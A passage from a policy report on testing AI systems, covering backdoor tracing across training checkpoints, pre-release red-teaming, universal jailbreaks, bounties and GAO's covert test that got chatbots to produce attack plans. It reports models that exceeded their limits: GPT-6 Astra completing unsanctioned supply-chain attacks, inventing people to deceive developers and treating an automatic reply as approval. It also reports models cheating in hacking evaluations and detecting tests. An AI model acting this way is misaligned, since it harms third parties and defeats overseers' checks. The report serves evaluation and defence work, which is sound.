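| Pre-training | Signed checkpoints, with the training error and the data used since the last one | Whether each checkpoint matches its signature; behaviour and internal activity |
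| Post-training | The person or model that wrote each example; who approved changes | Differences between the model before and after |
| Pre-release testing | A signed copy of the approved model and its test results | Whether the model awaiting release is the approved one |
| Deployment | A fingerprint of the approved weights | Whether the model in use still matches |

Banerjee and Aarne point to subliminal learning as a reason to record which model wrote each synthetic example. In subliminal learning, a model can pick up another model's traits by training on its output, even when the text is unrelated to those traits. This works only if both models come from the same base model, which is common when a developer uses one version of its assistant to help train the next. A backdoor could therefore pass from one version to another through text that looks harmless.

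A signed checkpoint has a checksum and proof of who approved it, so nobody can replace it later without leaving evidence. But the signature doesn't show that the training was clean. If poisoned data gave the model a backdoor, the signed checkpoint will contain it too. Between checkpoints, the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to check them against. Auditors can't easily check the result by repeating the run either, because training normally involves some randomness.

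Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving everything at every training step would create major storage problems, and a rough calculation supports them. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model takes up 10 terabytes. Saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take a million terabytes, not counting the other records. Saving 100 checkpoints would take only 1,000 terabytes, which seems a reasonable compromise if the developer also records which data it used between checkpoints.

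Banerjee and Aarne want developers to run automated tests on every checkpoint, including those from the middle of training. This gives an earlier warning and helps investigators work out when a backdoor appeared. If the blue team discovers the tax-form trigger in the finished assistant, it can try the trigger on the old checkpoints. If the trigger works on checkpoint 40 but not on checkpoint 39, the data the model saw in between is the best place to start looking. The poisoned data may start earlier, since Souly and colleagues' models learned their backdoors from documents spread throughout training.

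This kind of search will miss some backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne describe "inductive backdoors", which a model learns by generalising from its training examples, so neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the data. Investigators could read every document the model was trained on between two checkpoints and find nothing wrong. The developer could still go back to checkpoint 39 and train again on different data, but it wouldn't know which documents to leave out.

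## Testing a finished model before release

Most outside testing happens between the end of training and the launch, and it concentrates on the model's capabilities and safeguards. A thorough test has six steps:

1. **State the harm and the attacker's resources.** For example, a chemistry student working alone, with a month, $10,000 and several accounts under false names, wants workable instructions for a nerve agent. The testers also decide in advance what will count as success.
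2. **Measure capability with the safeguards off.** They get the best answers they can, and a specialist compares these with what the student could find without the model.
3. **Attack with the safeguards on.** The testers try to get the same answers from the product that customers will use.
4. **Grade severity.** They record how harmful the answers are, how many requests the attack works on, how much skill it takes, and whether the developer would notice.
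5. **Let the developer repair the flaws.**
6. **Retest.** The testers repeat the old attacks, try variations on them, and check that the product still answers harmless questions.

How testers describe the attacker affects every later judgement. If a jailbreak takes a specialist a working day to develop, a student may never find it, but a foreign intelligence agency could. Testers measure the model's capabilities before attacking its safeguards because they need the unprotected model's answers for comparison.

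### Measuring what the model can do

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes an experiment that measured how much frontier models help non-experts write laboratory plans for recovering a virus. Some participants used the models, and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high in the group with the models, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the group with the models would have. The institute scores AI-written plans on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacks an essential component, and it has tried some plans in a real laboratory to check the scores. The experiment measured help only with planning, and much work remains between a feasible plan and a finished virus.

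Hacking is easier to test from start to finish. UK AISI and the security company SpecterOps built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports results, published in December, from a test in which models with their safeguards off had to take control of the simulated company's research computers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

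| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Some features of the test made it too easy. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, and the company had no security staff to respond. One of the usual Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. But UK AISI says better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the models' results.

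The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models is therefore better supported than any claim about real companies. Irregular, a private testing firm, found a similar jump with its own tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 15% to 30% on medium ones.

Someone also has to read how the model reached its answer, because a model that finds the answer in a badly hidden file hasn't shown that it can break into a system. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

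### Why testers need both results

Suppose testers compare two models. Model A knows little chemistry and has poor safeguards, while Model B knows a lot and has good ones. Testing only the models' knowledge of chemistry or only their safeguards can be misleading.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Workable answers with safeguards off | 2% | 80% |
| Attacks that get past the safeguards | 90% | 3% |
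| Workable answers per 100 attacks | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| The same, after someone publishes a jailbreak that always works | 2 | 80 |

On the day of the test, the two models are about equally likely to help an attacker, although a tester would rate Model B 30 times safer on safeguards alone and 40 times more dangerous on capability alone. Model B could become far more dangerous overnight if its safeguards failed, and anyone who stole its weights could remove the safeguards. It therefore needs frequent attacks on its safeguards and good protection for its weights. Model A mainly needs another capability test whenever the developer improves it, because its next version may know much more chemistry and have the same poor safeguards.

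Testers can't infer a model's resistance to attacks from its capability, or the reverse. UK AISI compared models' scores on a hard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The effort a developer puts into safeguards seems to matter much more. Developers can use the capability result to decide how much effort to make. For example, after concluding that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, OpenAI required safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

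### What CAISI and UK AISI found in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released the most detailed public accounts of government testing, each describing its work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and other software for a customer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI filters that screen conversations with Claude for attempts to obtain forbidden material.

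| Testers and target | Access | Flaws | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Unreleased safeguards, a model without some of its protections, internal policies, the monitoring models' written reasoning | Universal jailbreaks; settings that let harmful text in or out unchecked | Changed settings, better enforcement, more training for the filters |
| CAISI: ChatGPT Agent | Early access, then the released product | Two security flaws that together exposed users' accounts | Fixed within one business day |
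| Both: Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Models with full, partial or no protection; design documents; known flaws; the filters' scores | False assurances that fooled the filters; disguised requests; universal jailbreaks | Patches, and a new design for the safeguards |

The flaws in ChatGPT Agent could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged in to. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI says that CAISI at first considered the flaws useless to an attacker, but CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that view to OpenAI's engineers. Either way, a tester who had graded the flaws on the first day would have badly underestimated their severity.

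UK AISI's work with OpenAI began in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met roughly once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Testing the whole product was especially useful because some flaws came from how OpenAI had connected the parts and would not have appeared in a test of the model or a filter alone.

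Anthropic let testers develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it as Anthropic turned on more safeguards. It fixed most of the flaws it describes with patches or better filters. But one universal jailbreak hid harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards against the whole class of attack. This was probably the most valuable finding, since a patch for that one jailbreak might have worked only until somebody varied the attack.

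These accounts come from the companies, which had good reason to choose examples that turned out well. NIST refers readers to the companies' posts, as does UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. OpenAI doesn't say whether it fixed every problem in the dozen or more reports. Still, the posts describe serious flaws that the companies' own tests had missed, which is good evidence that the outside testers were useful.

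### How long it takes to find a universal jailbreak

UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by late 2025, so a pass or fail result would have been of little use to developers. The institute instead measures how long its experts take to find such a jailbreak. The jailbreak counts only if the model's answers are then nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

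| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Different kinds of request | 10 minutes for other harmful content | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5 in 2026, hacking | – | 6 hours |

The 10-minute attack in the first comparison used a public jailbreak, while the 7-hour attack required inventing a new one. That is a fortyfold improvement, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours. The next two comparisons, from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), show that the improvement was narrow, because developers had put most of their effort into biology. Davies also says that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

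The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder. UK AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. The drop from seven hours to six doesn't mean that safeguards got worse, because the earlier figure was for biology. Hacking is probably harder to guard against, since a security engineer and a criminal often ask for the same thing. Six hours may even be an improvement for hacking, but the series has no earlier hacking figure to compare it with.

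The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard also don't reflect the risk of getting caught. OpenAI had switched off account bans for UK AISI's testers, but by the end of their work in 2025, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned. According to VentureBeat, one filter on ChatGPT Agent caught 96% of biology-related content and a second monitor caught 84% of content about weapons. If the monitor checked only what the filter flagged, the pair would catch about 81% of harmful messages. That isn't everything, but an attacker who needed hundreds of attempts would almost certainly trigger a warning. A patient attacker could open new accounts, so the developer also has to recognise returning users.

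In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. A tester could now spend an hour setting up the software and leave it running for a week, so expert hours alone will soon be a poor measure of how hard a system is to break. A public programme should also report how much computing the attack used and how many warnings it set off.

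### What GPT-6 Astra did without permission

Testers can also find out what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI gave it hacking tasks in a simulation and watched whether it attacked targets outside the test. The institute was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which someone corrupts software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed one:

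| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The test had no internet access, and UK AISI had switched off the filters meant to block hacking. The agents also received a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Astra invented people to deceive the software's developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were part of the test, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

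The 29.2% figure applies to a model without its usual filters, in a situation that encouraged rule-breaking, so it doesn't describe what customers should expect. It does show that the filters matter a great deal, because the model didn't reliably follow the rules without them.

OpenAI's own tests gave nearly the opposite ranking. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes giving the models extremely hard hacking problems, with decoys nearby that they could attack to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. Astra also ignored warnings in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

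Both sets of results could be right. A more skilful model will finish more of the attacks it starts, which would raise Astra's score in UK AISI's test even if it were no more inclined to misbehave. But the institute also saw more unsanctioned activity of other kinds, so skill may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI's decoys tested only one narrow kind of temptation, and the company warns that a clean result doesn't prove that Astra will respect every boundary. A reader who had only OpenAI's system card would have concluded that Astra was much better than its predecessor at staying within its task. This is a strong argument for giving outside testers a say in which situations to test.

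### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

A sponsor can pay a few experts, offer prizes to a crowd, or run software that tries thousands of attacks. FAR.AI, a non-profit, compared expert and automated attacks on the same four models in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the software it built to combine more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations on each model and 500 guided by experts. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

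| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

When each jailbreak is counted as a separate attack, expert guidance made success 12 times as likely on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The experts' attacks were also much more likely to work in three or more areas at once. But random search without human steering was enough to show that both models had a problem. Finding a working jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI puts the cost above $14,200 for the other two models, since its search never succeeded on them.

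Both kinds of attack used the same collection of public techniques. The search could therefore find a jailbreak like UK AISI's 10-minute one, but it would probably miss one like the 7-hour jailbreak, which the institute's experts had to invent. FAR.AI's test can show that a developer has neglected known problems, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to a determined expert.

The best-known crowdsourced test is Anthropic's bounty on its Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues report that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 or more hours attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. To win, they had to find a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody did. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic had to build a less restrictive version.

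In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the new version. By its count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight levels of questions. Four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000. The change in results shows why a retest has to include harmless questions. Without them, a filter that blocks nearly everything would pass, and the developer would then have to loosen it before launch.

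CAISI and UK AISI later found several universal jailbreaks in the classifiers. Unlike the public, they could read the design documents and see the filter's score for each attempt, so they knew when they were getting closer. Because of this extra help, and because the two groups attacked different versions, the results don't prove that government experts are better than a crowd. A crowd is still useful because its members try ideas that a small team wouldn't. Anthropic says that bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams find complex flaws that need deep technical knowledge.

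An automated attacker can also make a model look safer than it is if the developer trained the model to resist it. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, and then used GPT-Red to test how often hidden instructions in a web page or document could redirect them. The failure rate fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. Gray Swan, an outside company, tested the same models with 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario fell only threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two tests measure slightly different things, but the gap suggests that Astra improved more against GPT-Red than against attackers in general. In its separate jailbreak tests, OpenAI guards against this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it didn't use in training.

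| Attackers | What they do well | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Invent new attacks and combine flaws in different parts of a product | Topics and languages they have no time to try |
| Crowd | Try many unusual ideas | Flaws that require inside knowledge |
| Automated | Repeat thousands of attacks cheaply after every change | Attacks unlike those in their collection or training |

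*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) also favours combining automation with human oversight. It would be sensible to run the cheap automated search first. If it finds a universal jailbreak for $58, the developer should fix that before anyone pays an expert. Experts can then spend their time on the defences the software couldn't break. A bounty fits best near the end, when the product is stable enough to show to the public.

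### How pre-release tests go wrong

The most common problem is too little time. Even if testers find a jailbreak in seven hours, a one-week test also has to include the capability test, the repair and the retest. If the testers find a jailbreak on Wednesday and the developer redesigns a filter by Friday, nobody has time to attack the new filter. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but used that access mainly to learn how the system worked and red-teamed the product after its release, when customers were already using it.

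Capability tests can also be slow. Running GPT-6 Astra through Zero Energy 12 times, one after another, would take about three weeks at the median speed. Testers can run several copies at once, since each run costs only a few hundred dollars, but they shouldn't stop runs early to save money. UK AISI found in 2026 that agents could solve harder tasks when given more compute, so a test with a small budget may make a dangerous model look harmless.

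According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), some models can tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly, which can make test results misleading.

The tested version may also differ from the one the public gets. After UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. The public therefore had no independent evidence that the new safeguards worked. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI says that UK AISI tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards against hacking, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This may well be true, but UK AISI's test can't confirm it because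 the safeguards were off.

Checking the fingerprint of the weights would reveal a change to the model, but not a filter that somebody forgot to switch on. The testers should therefore repeat their most serious attacks on the live product on launch day, through an ordinary customer account. If the developer has already blocked those attacks, repeating them should take only a few hours.

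## Testing products in public use

Repeating the most serious attacks on launch day shows whether the developer has blocked them in the product released that day, but the product may be very different a few months later. Suppose the tax office's assistant can only answer questions at launch, and the office later lets it issue refunds. Nobody could have tested how it handles refunds before release, because it could not yet issue them. Developers also replace the underlying model. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described an industry that released new models several times a year and had attracted more than 100 million users.

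A public product's many users find things that a small team of testers doesn't. If one user in a million would stumble on a particular jailbreak, a team of 20 testers would almost certainly miss it, but about 100 people out of 100 million would find it. If one of them posts it online, everyone else can copy it. Copying takes little skill, which is why UK AISI once needed only ten minutes with a public jailbreak.

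Attackers are also moving from typing prompts to running agents that work on their own, according to written testimony for a June 2026 hearing of the House Homeland Security Committee. The witness reported that a group with suspected links to China had used an agent against Asian technology companies. The agent could map a target and choose its next tool without waiting for a person.

One advantage of release is that the developer can watch real attackers. Developers told GAO in 2024 that they monitor how people use their models, and one said it restricts users who break its rules. An outsider can properly check such claims only if the monitoring staff don't know about the test.

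A public programme can test a released product in three main ways. In a covert test, investigators pose as ordinary customers and don't tell the developer. In a public exercise, a public body recruits volunteers to attack products whose owners have agreed to take part. A competition or bounty pays people for successful attacks and can stay open for as long as the sponsor has money.

### GAO's covert test

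GAO normally audits government programmes, but in spring 2026 it tested four commercial chatbots without the companies' knowledge. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had asked it how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or the economy. GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same main title as the 2024 report, on 18 November 2026.

According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO used survey and web-traffic data to pick four of the most popular American platforms: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. It then randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a bombing intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. Random assignment kept the investigators from giving each platform the scenario they expected it to fail.

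Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, the consumer models available that spring. These labels don't identify exactly which products GAO tested, since the GPT-5 series alone includes several models with different safeguards.

All four platforms produced information that could help an attacker, each in less than 12 hours of testing. Two produced plans for an explosive device. Of the two given the grid scenario, one suggested a drone and the other firearms. (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes both grid plans as drone attacks, but GAO's table doesn't.) Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, and the investigators got around them with techniques GAO calls common. GAO withheld its prompts and didn't say which platform produced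 which plan.

GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the chatbots' plans would work. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander looked at one of the explosives plans and confirmed that the device would have worked. GAO concluded that the plans were "largely viable".

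The chatbots' attack plans still contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the two explosives plans were completely free of hallucinations (facts made up by a model). That seems too strong, because only two of the four plans gave an exact date, and according to Homeland Security News Wire those were the explosives plans, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. Walsh may have been thinking only of the instructions for the device. For safety, GAO modified some checks and didn't test every instruction.

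### What the companies' monitoring did

The companies' reactions may be the most useful part of the test, because few other exercises can measure them. One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether these removals were safety measures or errors. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says both platforms tested with the grid scenario removed information they had already provided. The fourth company apparently only refused some requests.

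A real attacker would have had the plan by the time any of this happened. A suspension afterwards still has some value, since it makes the next attempt harder and could lead to a call to the police.

OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker who tried UK AISI's 2025 attacks, but these results make that less reassuring. GAO's investigators had no exemption from bans, and all of them got what they wanted before any ban. The comparison is rough, because UK AISI was attacking biology safeguards, where developers have put in the most work, and GAO needed less than a day for each platform. Still, it suggests that sponsors shouldn't assume monitoring will stop an attacker in time until somebody has tested it without warning.

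### The companies' objections

WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarises letters from all four companies. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had kept working on safety with each release. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them.

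Anthropic also objected that the tests captured a single moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between platforms. GAO agreed with all of this. It ran one test per platform, and gave each platform only one of the two scenarios. If one plan was worse than another, the reason could be the model, the scenario or the investigator's luck that day. (What four successes in four tests do prove is a separate question.)

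OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. The objection is serious because a plan that an experienced investigator makes with a chatbot's help doesn't show what a beginner could do with the same chatbot. GAO replied that its methodology section gave more detail and that ChatGPT had eventually provided usable information.

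Anthropic also questioned whether AI had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and this objection is harder to answer. GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". But it also told Anthropic that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, so "weeks or months" is an estimate, and it's the least supported claim in the report. GAO could have included a comparison group that had only the internet, as UK AISI did in its experiment on virus recovery.

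OpenAI offered some evidence of improvement by replaying the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has checked this result. A replay is also an easy test to pass, because GAO's investigators could change their approach whenever ChatGPT refused, while a replayed request stays the same however the new model answers. The replay therefore doesn't show how long Astra would resist the same investigators.

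A better version of GAO's test would not take much more of testers' time. Testing all four platforms on both scenarios, with five investigators working separately on each combination, would take 40 tests. At 12 hours each, they would take at most 480 hours, or 12 weeks' work for one person. Checking 40 plans would take longer, because few people are qualified to do it and GAO's checks included site visits. The sponsor could have experts check a random sample. Adding five investigators per scenario who use only a search engine would also answer Anthropic's question.

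Speed is a bigger problem for GAO. Its audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, although the tests took less than 48 hours in total. At least five months passed between the tests and publication, and by then the companies could correctly say that their products had changed. The report did get attention, and Hassan, who takes over the Senate's homeland security committee in January, has promised an early hearing on AI. As with Eligible Receiver 97, a covert test may be more useful for persuading politicians than for showing engineers what to fix.

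### Organised public exercises

Most people who use a tax office's chatbot are more likely to be harmed by wrong advice about a deadline, or by an answer that makes sense in English but is insulting in another language, than by anything involving bombs or power grids. Ordinary people are well placed to notice these everyday problems, and public red-team exercises recruit them in large numbers.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that trains people to evaluate AI, organised all three with government partners.

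| Exercise | Who took part | What they attacked | What they tried to cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA pilot, with NIST, online | 457 adults living in the US | Three language models | Harmful food advice, bad travel plans, film and TV spoilers |
| CAMLIS security conference, with an unnamed US government body, in person | Two teams drawn from ARIA's 30 top scorers | Office software from four owners | Failures in six categories of risk |
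| Singapore, with its media regulator IMDA, online and in person | People from nine countries | Language models | Cultural bias in nine languages |

ARIA (Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI) is NIST's programme for studying how AI systems behave in realistic use. Any US resident over 18 could enrol. The pilot worked like a capture-the-flag contest, in which security students score points by breaking into practice systems. Participants had to get as many rule-breaking answers as they could from a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film guide.

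Spoilers were a sensible choice for a government test. A film guide that must not reveal the ending and a model that must not explain a nerve agent both have to withhold information from a persistent user. If a participant posts the winning prompt online, the worst result is a spoiled film, so the organisers could admit 457 strangers without background checks. However, developers put far more work into protecting weapons knowledge than film endings, so a high failure rate on spoilers is weak evidence of how often models would reveal information about nerve agents.

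The CAMLIS exercise also tested part of NIST's published list of generative AI risks. The two teams used that part to organise their attacks, then judged whether it helped. This is a good use of a red team, because a category that looks clear in an official document may be useless to someone who has to decide whether a particular answer belongs in it.

In Singapore, the organisers looked for bias that depends on language and culture. For example, a model might avoid an ethnic stereotype in English but repeat it in Malay, in a joke that only a local reader would recognise. An engineer in California wouldn't know to look for it, and someone would have to write a scoring rule before an automated attacker could test for it. Kennedy and colleagues say that the exercise produced useful data for new benchmarks, and that Singapore's government is following up on the areas it identified.

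The case for public exercises is plausible, but these three don't prove it. Kennedy and colleagues call the CAMLIS results scientifically significant, yet their short paper has no success rates, scoring rules or examples of failures for any of the exercises. It also doesn't compare the participants with specialists, so it gives no evidence that the public found anything specialists would have missed. Several authors worked for Humane Intelligence and one for IMDA, so they were largely judging their own work.

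The organisers specifically invited AI researchers, security professionals, software engineers, lawyers and policymakers, so the participants weren't all laypeople. Choosing the CAMLIS team from the top scorers probably made the team more skilled, but it may also have excluded people whose unusual experience was the reason for recruiting the public. A sponsor could avoid this by filling half the places by score and the other half at random from everyone who completed the first round.

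The owners of the CAMLIS products had applied to take part. Kennedy and colleagues see this as a benefit, because small companies that build products on someone else's model often can't afford a red team. This is a fair point that a programme concentrating on five frontier developers could easily overlook. But a programme that relies on applications will miss companies that expect the results to embarrass them.

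### Competitions and bounties

Public exercises last for a few days or weeks, and most participants are new to the work. Competitions attract people who enjoy breaking models and get better at it each time. In the 2025 contest run by Zou, Lin and colleagues, with support from UK AISI, entrants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios, trying to make them break a rule, for instance by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

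About 3.3% of the attacks succeeded, but attackers can keep trying. When the researchers turned the best attacks into a benchmark for 19 models, nearly all of the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model also often worked on others, so a flaw that one developer fixes can remain in its competitors' products unless somebody tells them about it.

Zou and colleagues found little connection between an agent's resistance to attack and its size, general ability or computing time per answer. This agrees with UK AISI's estimate that capability explains only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. A tax office that pays more for a more capable model therefore shouldn't expect it to handle email from strangers more safely.

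Testers can also reuse attacks collected in such competitions on other models. When Gray Swan reused some of its own in 2026, they succeeded about a third as often on GPT-6 Astra as on GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that a newer and more capable model can be much more resistant when its developer works on the problem. The result probably overstates Astra's resistance a little, because people wrote the attacks for other models and could adapt them in a new competition.

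A bounty is the simplest kind of competition to keep running, and it is cheap. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, the $55,000 in prizes worked out to about $15 per hour of attacking. Most participants earned nothing and took part for fun or for the chance of winning. Low payouts suit a sponsor with little money, but an expert with a valuable jailbreak might get more for it from a criminal.

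Prizes also influence which flaws people look for. If the rules reward entrants for getting any agent to leak a customer's address, they will look for the easiest agent and address to target, and submit small variations on what worked before. They have little reason to spend a week on a subtle flaw that the rules don't reward. An average success rate from a competition therefore partly reflects which targets were popular. The organisers can reduce the problem by paying more for the first attack of a new kind, paying nothing for near-copies, and keeping one prize for serious failures they didn't foresee.

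### Choosing a format

| Format | Good for finding out | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Covert test | Whether a customer can get dangerous help, and whether the developer notices | Too few attempts; old results; developers can't reproduce the attack |
| Public exercise | How a product fails people with different languages, jobs and needs | Volunteers differ from typical users; weapons are too dangerous to include |
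| Competition or bounty | Which new attacks work as the product changes | Entrants chase prizes and neglect everything else |

Only a covert test gives a fair measure of monitoring, because during an announced competition the developer's staff expect attacks and may have agreed not to ban anyone. But the developer doesn't give covert testers a copy of the model without safeguards, so if a chatbot gives them a useless plan, they can't tell whether it withheld a better one or couldn't produce one. Failing to get a dangerous plan is therefore weak evidence of safety. Covert testers also have no permission to break the terms of service, so a university or private firm would take a legal risk that Congress's own auditor can probably ignore. Whoever runs such a test should tell a senior police contact beforehand, in case the developer reports the investigators.

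A public exercise suits harms that ordinary people can easily recognise and safely discuss. Before offering its assistant in Spanish, the tax office might ask 200 Spanish-speaking taxpayers to try to get wrong advice from it. Asking them to try to steal the model's weights would teach the office little. The office should also have a few specialists attack the same product for the same number of hours. It could then see what the public had added, which Kennedy and colleagues' paper can't show.

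A bounty is best for a product that changes every few weeks, because the sponsor doesn't have to recruit new testers after each update. But the sponsor needs enough staff to read the submissions. Even if only 3% of 10,000 submissions are real, staff have to find those 300 and reproduce them, and automated attackers will make it easy to send in thousands more. Asking entrants for a working demonstration on a test account would remove most of the invalid submissions.

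Findings from one format can also guide tests in another. If someone finds a jailbreak through the bounty in March and the developer reports a repair in April, covert testers can try a variation of the jailbreak from an ordinary account in June. The developer won't know in advance which repairs the testers will check.

### Covert tests of agents

GAO asked chatbots for text, so a person would still have had to carry out any plan they produced. Walsh told Cybernews that today's chatbots are like a travel agent who can plan a holiday but not book it, which AI agents may one day do. GAO warned in December 2025 that AI agents could complete complex malicious instructions, such as writing and sending fraudulent emails without a person's help.

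This makes covert testing more dangerous. If investigators had secretly given an agent a task like those in GAO's test, the agent might have contacted real people or probed a real company's network. The developer could not have stopped it quickly, because its staff wouldn't have known about the test. The accidents of summer 2026 happened in tests that the organisers knew about and were supposed to control.

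Testers can get permission from the organisation that uses the agent and keep the test secret from the developer. For example, a tax office could create 50 fictitious taxpayers, and investigators could then email its assistant hidden instructions to send them one of the fictitious files. If the assistant obeys, no real taxpayer loses anything, and the office can see whether its own staff or the developer noticed. Before the first email, the office should block the assistant's access to real files in that session and redirect all the assistant's outgoing mail to a test server. It should also give one person outside the monitoring team the power to switch the assistant off.

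## Testing AI used in defence, energy and finance

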